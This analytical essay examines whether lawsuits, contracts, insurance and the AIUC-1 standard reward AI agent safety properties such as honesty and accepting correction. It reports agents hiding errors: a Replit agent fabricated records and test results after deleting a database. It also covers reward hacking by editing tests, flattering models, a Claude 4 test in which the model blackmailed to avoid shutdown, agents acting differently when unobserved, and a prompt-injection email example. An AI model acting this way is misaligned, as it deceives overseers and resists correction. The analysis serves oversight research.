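A company selling shares has to tell investors what could hurt its business, so its stock market filing is a good place to look for legal motives. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts their length at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

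Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports Anthropic's warning that agents could cause harm while acting for users and expose the company to large claims, and that it is uncertain how far its contracts would protect it. Anthropic also warned that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention or damage to its reputation.

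These warnings give Anthropic a financial reason to invest in safety, but don't show that it acted on that reason. In their letter to shareholders, the founders write that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Press accounts of the filing mention no safety project that Anthropic began in order to reduce legal claims or satisfy an insurer.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company devotes little space to risks to everyone else. That is partly because such filings are meant to inform investors about risks to their investment, which makes the filings better evidence of what a company fears than of why it spends money.

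Investors could still press AI companies about liability before anyone wins a lawsuit. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst treats misbehaving agents as an operational risk that could lead to legal liability and tighter regulation. Shareholders who agree might ask for more spending on safety, or only for better contracts.

### Grading the evidence

The grades below show how well each case supports the claim that legal or commercial pressure caused the change. "Strong" means the company was openly responding to that pressure. "Moderate" means the change closely followed the pressure but has other plausible causes, and "weak" means there is little evidence beyond a possible motive.

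| Change | Pressure | Reason given | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's copyright promise, 2023 | Buyers' worries | Buyers' worries | Strong |
| Replit's separation of databases, 2025 | Customer's public complaint | The deletion | Strong |
| Character.AI's limits for minors, 2024–25 | Lawsuits, regulators, press | For the 2025 ban, press reports and regulators' questions | Moderate |
| ChatGPT's parental controls, 2025 | Lawsuit | Protecting young users | Moderate |
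| Vendors' fixes for AIUC-1 | Certification and insurance | Customers' trust | Weak |
| OpenAI's training pause, 2026 | Possible lawsuits, planned share sale | Hugging Face breach | Weak |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Possible lawsuits, reputation | Failed safety tests | Weak |

Both strong cases involve customers, and only Replit's concerns an agent's mistake. The evidence that insurers have changed agents is very thin.

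### Reducing liability without improving the agent

A company can also respond to legal risk by changing who pays. OpenAI's clause making customers responsible for their agents' actions and Google Cloud's wider indemnity both date from autumn 2026. Neither makes an agent more reliable, and both require little beyond legal drafting. Their timing is consistent with a response to growing legal risk, but also with the routine writing of terms for a new kind of product.

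Character.AI's October 2024 safeguards included a revised notice reminding users that its characters aren't real people. The notice might help a confused teenager, but it would also help the company argue in court that nobody should have taken a character's words seriously.

Arbitration clauses move disputes from public courts to private hearings, so other victims and companies learn less from them. In September 2025 a mother told a Senate hearing that Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration under terms that capped its liability at $100. The company denied arguing that the cap applied to her case. OpenAI has required most American consumers to arbitrate disputes since 2023, before the families sued, so that clause can't have been a response to their suits.

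Asking users to review an agent's work can either prevent errors or shift the blame for them to the user. OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks and that ChatGPT or Codex users might have to review what was flagged, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Review can prevent errors if the user can see that the agent is about to delete a live database, but not if the warnings are so vague and frequent that the user approves them all.

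Companies can also ask lawmakers to limit their liability. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for certain catastrophes if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Like the proposed shields for certified companies, the bill would have weakened a developer's legal reason to reduce the risk further. Anthropic, by contrast, had supported liability for catastrophes that actually occur.

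Dropping a dangerous feature is harder to classify as an investment in reliability, because it prevents harm without improving the rest of the product. OpenAI dropped a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT in March 2026, after advisers warned that it could become a "suicide coach" and its age checks made too many errors. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) also attributes the decision to a change of business strategy.

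Riedenstein warns that European companies, especially small ones, may back away from AI if insurance becomes too expensive.

### How to measure the effect

Models improve every few months with or without a ruling, so counting errors before and after one would be misleading. Researchers need a comparison group of similar companies that haven't yet faced the same pressure.

Insurance renewals could provide a comparison between vendors with and without cover for AI errors. Suppose an insurer adds an AI exclusion to each vendor's errors and omissions policy when the policy first renews after 1 January. Half of its 200 vendors renew in January and half in July, for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. From January to June, only the January group has lost its AI cover. The figures below are invented, and assume that each group's agents perform 100 million tasks in each half-year.

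| Group | Destructive errors, July–December | Destructive errors, January–June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renews in January | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| Renews in July | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |

The July group's 10% fall in errors is an estimate of the effect of better models and other general improvements. Without the exclusion, the January group would probably also have had about 900 errors, so the exclusion prevented about 200. The true effect would be larger if vendors in the July group knew the exclusion was coming and prepared early.

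Researchers should also record how many tasks the agents performed and every change to the vendors' contracts. If the January group had 700 errors because it had stopped selling agents to hospitals, it would have narrowed its product without making it more reliable. If its error rate hadn't changed but its contracts disclaimed more liability, the exclusion would have shifted losses without preventing them.

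A certification requirement would allow a similar comparison. If a large buyer announced that after a certain date it would accept only certified agents, researchers could give secret tests to its suppliers and to similar vendors that didn't sell to it. The tests would have to start before the announcement, because vendors would begin preparing as soon as they heard about it.

This method doesn't work well for model providers. There are only a few large ones, and each tends to offer the same model everywhere, so a court ruling would leave almost no unaffected providers for comparison. Researchers would need internal documents, such as a budget request for safety work that cites expected legal claims, or the minutes of a meeting where the company decided to delay a release. Lawsuits sometimes force companies to hand over such records, although legal privilege would protect much of what their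 lawyers wrote.

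## Which safety properties are rewarded

Lawsuits, contracts and insurance premiums reward a safety property, meaning a desirable feature of an agent's behaviour, only if its failure leads to a claim or a lost customer, an outsider can measure the property, and the loss falls on a company that would pay to prevent it. For an insurer to reward the property, the policy must also cover the loss. An AI company could therefore respond to all of these pressures and still neglect much of what safety researchers want from an agent.

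The table applies these tests to seven properties. The last column is a judgement about how much pressure results.

| Property | Does failure lead to a claim? | Can an outsider measure it? | Does the loss fall on a company that pays? | Do insurers exclude it? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the task correctly | Often | Yes, except for rare errors | Usually the deployer | Some do; others cover false outputs by name | Moderate |
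| Staying within its authority | Often, if damage follows | Yes, from permissions and logs | Usually the deployer | Disputed if there was no intruder | Strong |
| Resisting manipulation | Often | Yes, by attacking the agent | Usually the deployer or vendor | Disputed under older policies | Strong |
| Accepting human correction | Rarely | Partly | Usually the deployer | Unclear | Weak |
| Reporting its own errors honestly | Rarely by itself | Yes, with complete logs | Often somebody who never finds out | Unclear | Weak |
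| Pursuing the intended goal | Only if somebody notices | Partly | The deployer or the public | Unclear | Weak |
| Behaving the same when unobserved | Not by itself | Barely | Whoever suffers the harm | Unclear | Very weak |

Underwriters strongly reward limits on an agent's authority because they can check what the agent is able to do without knowing anything about its motives. Zhu treats the power a company delegates to its agent as a main factor in the premium, since it affects how often losses happen and how large they are. An agent that drafts payments for a person to approve is a smaller risk than one that sends them itself, even if both run on the same model.

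Insurers' exclusions name causes of loss, such as generative AI or failures of the underlying model, and don't mention honesty or goals. The provider's training heavily influences how an agent responds to correction, whether it admits mistakes and how it behaves when unmonitored. A policy that excludes the model's failures could therefore leave losses from all of these behaviours uncovered, while still covering losses from mistakes in the permissions the deployer gave the agent.

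The law on intentional harm adds to the uncertainty. Leung and colleagues note that insurers have long refused to cover a policyholder's intentional wrongdoing. But an agent isn't a legal person, so its deception may not count as anyone's intentional wrongdoing. Trout and colleagues write that traditional policies don't adequately address cases where an agent deceives people against its developer's wishes.

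### The properties that are hard to reward

When an agent hides a mistake, any claim will usually be about the mistake itself, but hiding it makes the loss larger by delaying the repair. An outsider can test for this dishonesty by giving an agent a task that is bound to fail and comparing the agent's final report with a complete log of what it did. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't always honest about what it had done, which shows that a developer can measure this before release.

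It is harder to test whether an agent is pursuing the intended goal. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a coding agent might make a failing test pass by editing the test. This may count as a success under the customer's contract, because the contract uses the same measure. A tester can catch this with a second, hidden test, but has to know what the customer wanted.

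An agent's willingness to accept correction matters only when somebody tries to correct it, and serious refusals have so far come mainly from experiments. Zhu mentions a test reported by Anthropic in which Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail when it faced shutdown in an artificial scenario. Zhu considers such results useful evidence of how losses might arise, but not a record of actual losses. An insurer can more easily check whether the deployer can cut off the agent's access than whether the agent will accept correction. Being able to cut off access protects the deployer even if the agent wouldn't stop when asked, so this check gives nobody a reason to train a more cooperative model.

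An agent's behaviour when unobserved is the hardest safety property to measure, because a test is a form of observation. Suppose an agent makes a costly error in 1 of every 1,000 tasks when it appears to be under test, and in 1 of every 100 otherwise. An insurer that trusted the tests would charge a tenth of the right price. It would discover the problem when claims reached ten times the expected rate, and could raise the premium without knowing the cause. Claims can therefore create some incentive to improve even this property, if people notice the errors.

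### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is the standard most closely tied to insurance for agents. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* reproduces the January 2026 version, which had 49 requirements in six groups: 7 on data and privacy, 9 on security, 12 on safety, 4 on reliability, 15 on accountability and 2 on harm to society. Later versions may differ.

| Property | Closest requirements | What they leave out |
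|---|---|---|
| Completing the task correctly | D001 and D002, on false outputs | Work that is accurate but incomplete or unwanted |
| Staying within its authority | A003, B006, D003 and D004 | Little |
| Resisting manipulation | B001, B002 and B005 | Little |
| Accepting human correction | C007 and C009 | Whether the agent obeys |
| Reporting its own errors honestly | None directly | Whether the agent admits mistakes |
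| Pursuing the intended goal | None directly | Whether the agent games a measure |
| Behaving the same when unobserved | None | Whether tests match ordinary work |

The match is closest for limits on the agent's authority. A003 limits the agent to data it needs for its task, B006 restricts its actions to those that fit its declared objectives, and D003 is meant to stop it from using software tools in unauthorized ways. D004 has outsiders test its tool use at least every three months. To counter manipulation, B001 calls for outside testers to attack the agent, B002 for systems that detect attacks, and B005 for filters that block malicious instructions.

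Two requirements come close to covering human correction of the agent. C007 calls for alerts that flag risky outputs to a person, and C009 calls for a way to intervene. Neither includes a test of whether the agent stops when someone intervenes.

It is less clear whether honesty is rewarded. C003 requires safeguards against "deceptive content" and C010 requires outside tests for deception, but both list it alongside offensive language, angry replies and bad advice to users. An agent could pass such tests and still claim to have finished a job it had abandoned. E015 requires logs, which would help someone discover the false claim but would not make the agent more honest.

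None of the 49 requirements mentions reward hacking or differences between how an agent behaves in tests and at other times. The two requirements on harm to society, F001 and F002, concern people misusing an agent for cyberattacks or weapons, not an agent pursuing the wrong goal on its own.

AIUC's staff know about these problems. Trout and colleagues list reward hacking among the common failures of agents, along with scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. A standard for today's business customers may reasonably start with failures that already cost those customers money. But a company that does only what the certificate requires will have little reason to work on the other failures.

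### Errors that nobody finds

Insurers normally learn of an error when a customer files a claim, and customers won't file claims for losses they never discover. According to Trout and colleagues, agents often fail silently. Ordinary software may crash when something goes wrong, but an agent can keep running and produce faulty work that looks correct.

According to Trout and colleagues, the Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's live database in 2025 also fabricated about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. At the time, Lemkin made the broader complaint that the agent had hidden bugs behind invented data and false test results. The agent also told him, incorrectly, that the deleted data couldn't be restored.

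Lemkin was watching closely and checked. A busier customer might have seen thousands of plausible records and a list of passed tests and concluded that the agent was working well.

Suppose two agents each make 20 errors a year. One reports all of them, and each costs $50,000 to fix. The other hides 12, which keep doing damage and eventually cost $80,000 each.

| | Agent that reports its errors | Agent that hides 12 errors |
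|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 | 20 |
| Errors discovered | 20 | 8 |
| Claims paid | $1 million | $400,000 |
| Undiscovered harm | $0 | $960,000 |
| Total harm | $1 million | $1.36 million |

An insurer that set premiums from past claims would charge the honest agent's owner two and a half times as much, although the dishonest agent does more harm. Customers could make the same mistake by choosing the agent with fewer known failures. A vendor that trained its agent to admit errors would then face higher premiums and lose sales.

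Some errors are more likely to be discovered than others. A payment to the wrong account will probably turn up when somebody checks the books, but a job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects may never find out why. Some hidden errors lead to large claims years later. Under a claims-made policy, the insurer covering the company when the claim is made pays for it, so an insurer that expects its customer to switch to another insurer has less reason to look for old mistakes.

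Pricing an agent from its logs doesn't automatically solve the problem. The method that Xu and colleagues propose estimates the expected claim roughly as follows, leaving out the customer's own share:

expected claim = chance of a loss × attribution × insured part of the loss

Attribution runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how clearly the log would connect the agent's action to the loss. A 1% chance of a $200,000 loss produces an expected claim of $2,000 if attribution is 1, but $500 if it is 0.25. The lower figure may be right for the insurer, which can expect to pay less when the evidence is poor, but the victim's loss is the same in both cases.

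Xu and colleagues suggest lower coverage limits for losses that the evidence only partly verifies, such as harm from a model's written output, and suggest that customers pay a larger share of them. This gives customers a reason to keep better logs, but only for losses they know about.

### Harm with no claimant

Some harm is visible but too widely spread for any one person to sue over. Suppose a shopping agent steers 10 million people to products that cost each of them $2 more than necessary. The total loss is $20 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $2. A group lawsuit could combine the claims if the law recognized this kind of loss and the agent's terms didn't require private arbitration for every dispute.

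Often users haven't lost even $2. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it more flattering, then reversed it about a week later after users complained that the model was reinforcing people's delusions. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings. The model had learned to win approval, which isn't the same as being helpful, so this was a mild form of reward hacking. Someone seriously injured as a result might have had a legal claim, but the millions who received slightly worse advice did not.

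Trout and colleagues accept this limit. They write that public databases of AI incidents include diffuse harms to society that don't interest insurers, because nobody can bring a lawsuit over them.

An insurer can leave out the same harm when it decides on safeguards. Under the rule that Xu and colleagues propose, a person reviews an agent's action when the review would save more in expected claims than it costs. Suppose a review costs $20 and would prevent $12 of expected claims and $30 of small losses to the public. Society would save $42, more than the review costs, but under the rule the action would go ahead without review. A regulator could change the result by fining the company for the wider harm, which would give the company its own reason to pay for the review.

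### Fewer incidents per task, but larger ones

The third gap concerns averages. AIUC built one index of incidents involving advanced AI and another of how much people used it. From 2023 to 2025, Trout and colleagues report, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%. Incidents therefore doubled each year while usage became 4.5 times as large. Over two years the number of incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%:

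(2 × 2) ÷ (4.5 × 4.5) ≈ 0.20

Better models could explain the fall, and so could users who had learned where AI works well. The total number of incidents still quadrupled.

AIUC has a commercial interest in showing that agents are becoming insurable, but the report acknowledges the index's weaknesses. The data are noisy and cover only a few years, and the index combines many kinds of misuse and harmful output, so it is a poor guide to how often agents make destructive errors. The incident figures come from sources such as public databases, company disclosures and lawsuits, so they miss undiscovered errors. The usage figures partly reflect the amount of text that models process, which can rise because a model writes more for the same task. The 80% fall held up in tests of its sensitivity to the choice of data, but those tests can't correct a bias that all the sources share.

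Even a real fall in the rate of incidents wouldn't show that the worst ones were becoming less severe. The following figures are invented, apart from the growth rates.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 billion | 20.25 billion |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost of a typical incident | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the worst incident | $10,000 | $100 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 1 | 0.2 |
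| Average loss per task | 1 cent | 0.7 cents |

Both averages improve, although the worst incident is 10,000 times as costly. An insurer cares about the worst incident because it has to hold enough capital to pay for it, but only up to the policy's limit. If the limit were $50 million, halving the worst loss would save the insurer nothing.

Trout and colleagues see signs that real incidents are becoming more severe. Their examples run from Air Canada's invented refund policy in 2022 to Wolf River's suit against Google in 2025, and then to the suits over deaths, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also cite experiments in which models' capabilities improved faster than their reliability.

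A few prominent cases are weak evidence of a trend, and several of these amounts are claims or guesses rather than payments. The largest loss also tends to grow when there are more incidents, even if each incident is no more dangerous than before, just as the tallest person in a crowd of 4,000 is usually taller than the tallest in a crowd of 1,000. The change in what agents can do is better evidence. Air Canada's chatbot could only give a customer bad information, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

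### Controls that serve insurers and safety researchers

Advocates of insurance can reasonably reply that an insurer doesn't have to price honesty or good intentions if it can demand controls that work without them. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, even if it misunderstands its task, receives a malicious instruction or pursues a goal of its own. Safety researchers want such limits for the same reason.

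One example is the "rule of two", which Trout and colleagues suggest underwriters ask about. It allows an agent to do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, access private data, and either communicate with outsiders or make important changes inside the company. Suppose a customer service agent can do all three. An attacker could send it an email with hidden instructions to look up other customers' records and send them back. If the agent can't see those records or can't send messages, the attack fails even if the agent tries to follow the instructions.

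Leung and colleagues similarly argue that when an agent combines private data, untrusted material and outside communication, companies should fix the design before anyone insures it. But the rule of two isn't a complete defence. It wouldn't have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which involved no malicious message.

Human approval also serves both purposes, but it depends partly on the agent's honesty. If an agent describes a deletion as routine maintenance, a person may approve it. The approval screen should therefore show the exact command and the system it affects, instead of relying on the agent's summary.

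Logs and incident reports could make honesty easier to reward. Trout and colleagues want insurers to share a database of incidents that includes estimated losses, root causes and, where available, the agent's logs. If the reports also recorded who discovered each error and when, an insurer could calculate the share of errors that the agent reported before anyone else noticed them. It could then give vendors a financial reason to build agents that report their own errors, for example by charging a deductible of $10,000 for errors the agent reported promptly and $50,000 for the rest.

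Trout and colleagues also recommend asking how often people override an agent and whether their corrections take effect. The answers would help measure how the agent responds to human correction, but few overrides might mean that the agent is reliable or that nobody is checking it.

Some controls that sound sensible may do little, such as an insurer's requirement that agents in a team review one another's work. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents each correctly recognized the same scam, then became overconfident because they agreed with each other instead of checking independently.

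Agents in a team might also each leave a problem for another to handle. An insurer could require the vendor to make one agent responsible for safety checks, but should ask for tests showing that this reduces errors before giving a discount.

### Whether insurers would look for hidden errors

Investigating a claim can uncover failures besides the error that led to it. For example, an investigator looking into why an agent deleted a customer's records may find in the logs that the agent had been inventing test results for months. Insurers could expose such hidden failures by requiring a forensic report before they pay a large claim. But if an agent hides all its errors well, no one will file a claim and there will be no investigation.

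Random checks avoid that problem. If an agent hides an error in 1 of every 500 tasks, a review of 1,500 randomly chosen logs has about a 95% chance of including at least one hidden error. Rarer errors would require far more logs, just as they require longer tests. Reviewers might use another AI system to read the logs, though it would have to recognize the errors.

An insurer may not want to discover hidden errors made by an agent it already covers. In the earlier example, discovering the dishonest agent's 12 hidden errors could raise the insurer's claims that year by as much as $960,000. The insurer could then charge a more accurate premium, but it would gain from this only if the customer stayed. It has a better reason to check an applicant's logs before selling a policy, when it can still raise the price or refuse coverage.

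Insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging findings, and Trout and colleagues conclude that only governments can correct the incentive to do so, through disclosure rules or changes to liability law. The advocates' reply is therefore strongest for controls that prevent claims, such as limited permissions, and weaker for random log reviews, which may create claims at first.

Permission controls also make agents less useful to the customer. Businesses buy agents to save labour, so they will want to remove approval steps as agents improve. Higher premiums for more powerful agents would slow that removal. If businesses remove the steps anyway, they will depend more on the model's honesty and goals, which premiums hardly reward.

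### Testing insured agents on what premiums ignore

*Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Lovable became the first coding-agent platform certified under AIUC-1, with underwriting from Lloyd's. Now that certification covers coding agents, researchers can begin to check whether it also improves properties it doesn't measure.

Researchers could give Lovable's agent and similar uncertified agents the same secret tasks. Some tasks would contain a fault that the agent couldn't fix, to see whether it said so in its final report. Others would include a test that the agent could pass by cheating, or an order to stop halfway through. Researchers could also repeat tasks with and without signs of monitoring, to see whether the agent behaved differently when it appeared to be unobserved.

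Researchers could detect some of these differences with fairly few tests. If uncertified agents hid 10% of their failures and certified agents hid 5%, planting about 430 failures in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. However, hundreds of tests on Lovable would only show how Lovable behaves. To draw a conclusion about insurance, researchers would have to test many vendors and compare agents built on the same model, since otherwise any difference might come from Anthropic's or OpenAI's work rather than the vendor's.

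Vendors that seek insurance may also have been more careful from the start. Researchers should therefore test agents before their vendors apply for certification and again a year later, alongside agents whose vendors never apply. Lovable has already received its first certificate, so such a study would have to start with later applicants.

If certified agents became better at resisting attacks but hid as many failures as before, insurance would be rewarding only what it measures. If they hid more failures, vendors might have moved staff from honesty to certification work, or learned that fewer reported errors meant lower premiums. If certified agents became more honest and uncertified agents did not improve as much, that would be the best evidence that insurance can reward properties it doesn't price.

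Tests should be paired with random reviews of real logs by someone with no stake in the premium. A fall in claims would be reassuring if the reviewers also found fewer hidden errors, but if hidden errors rose, the agents would only have become better at looking safe.
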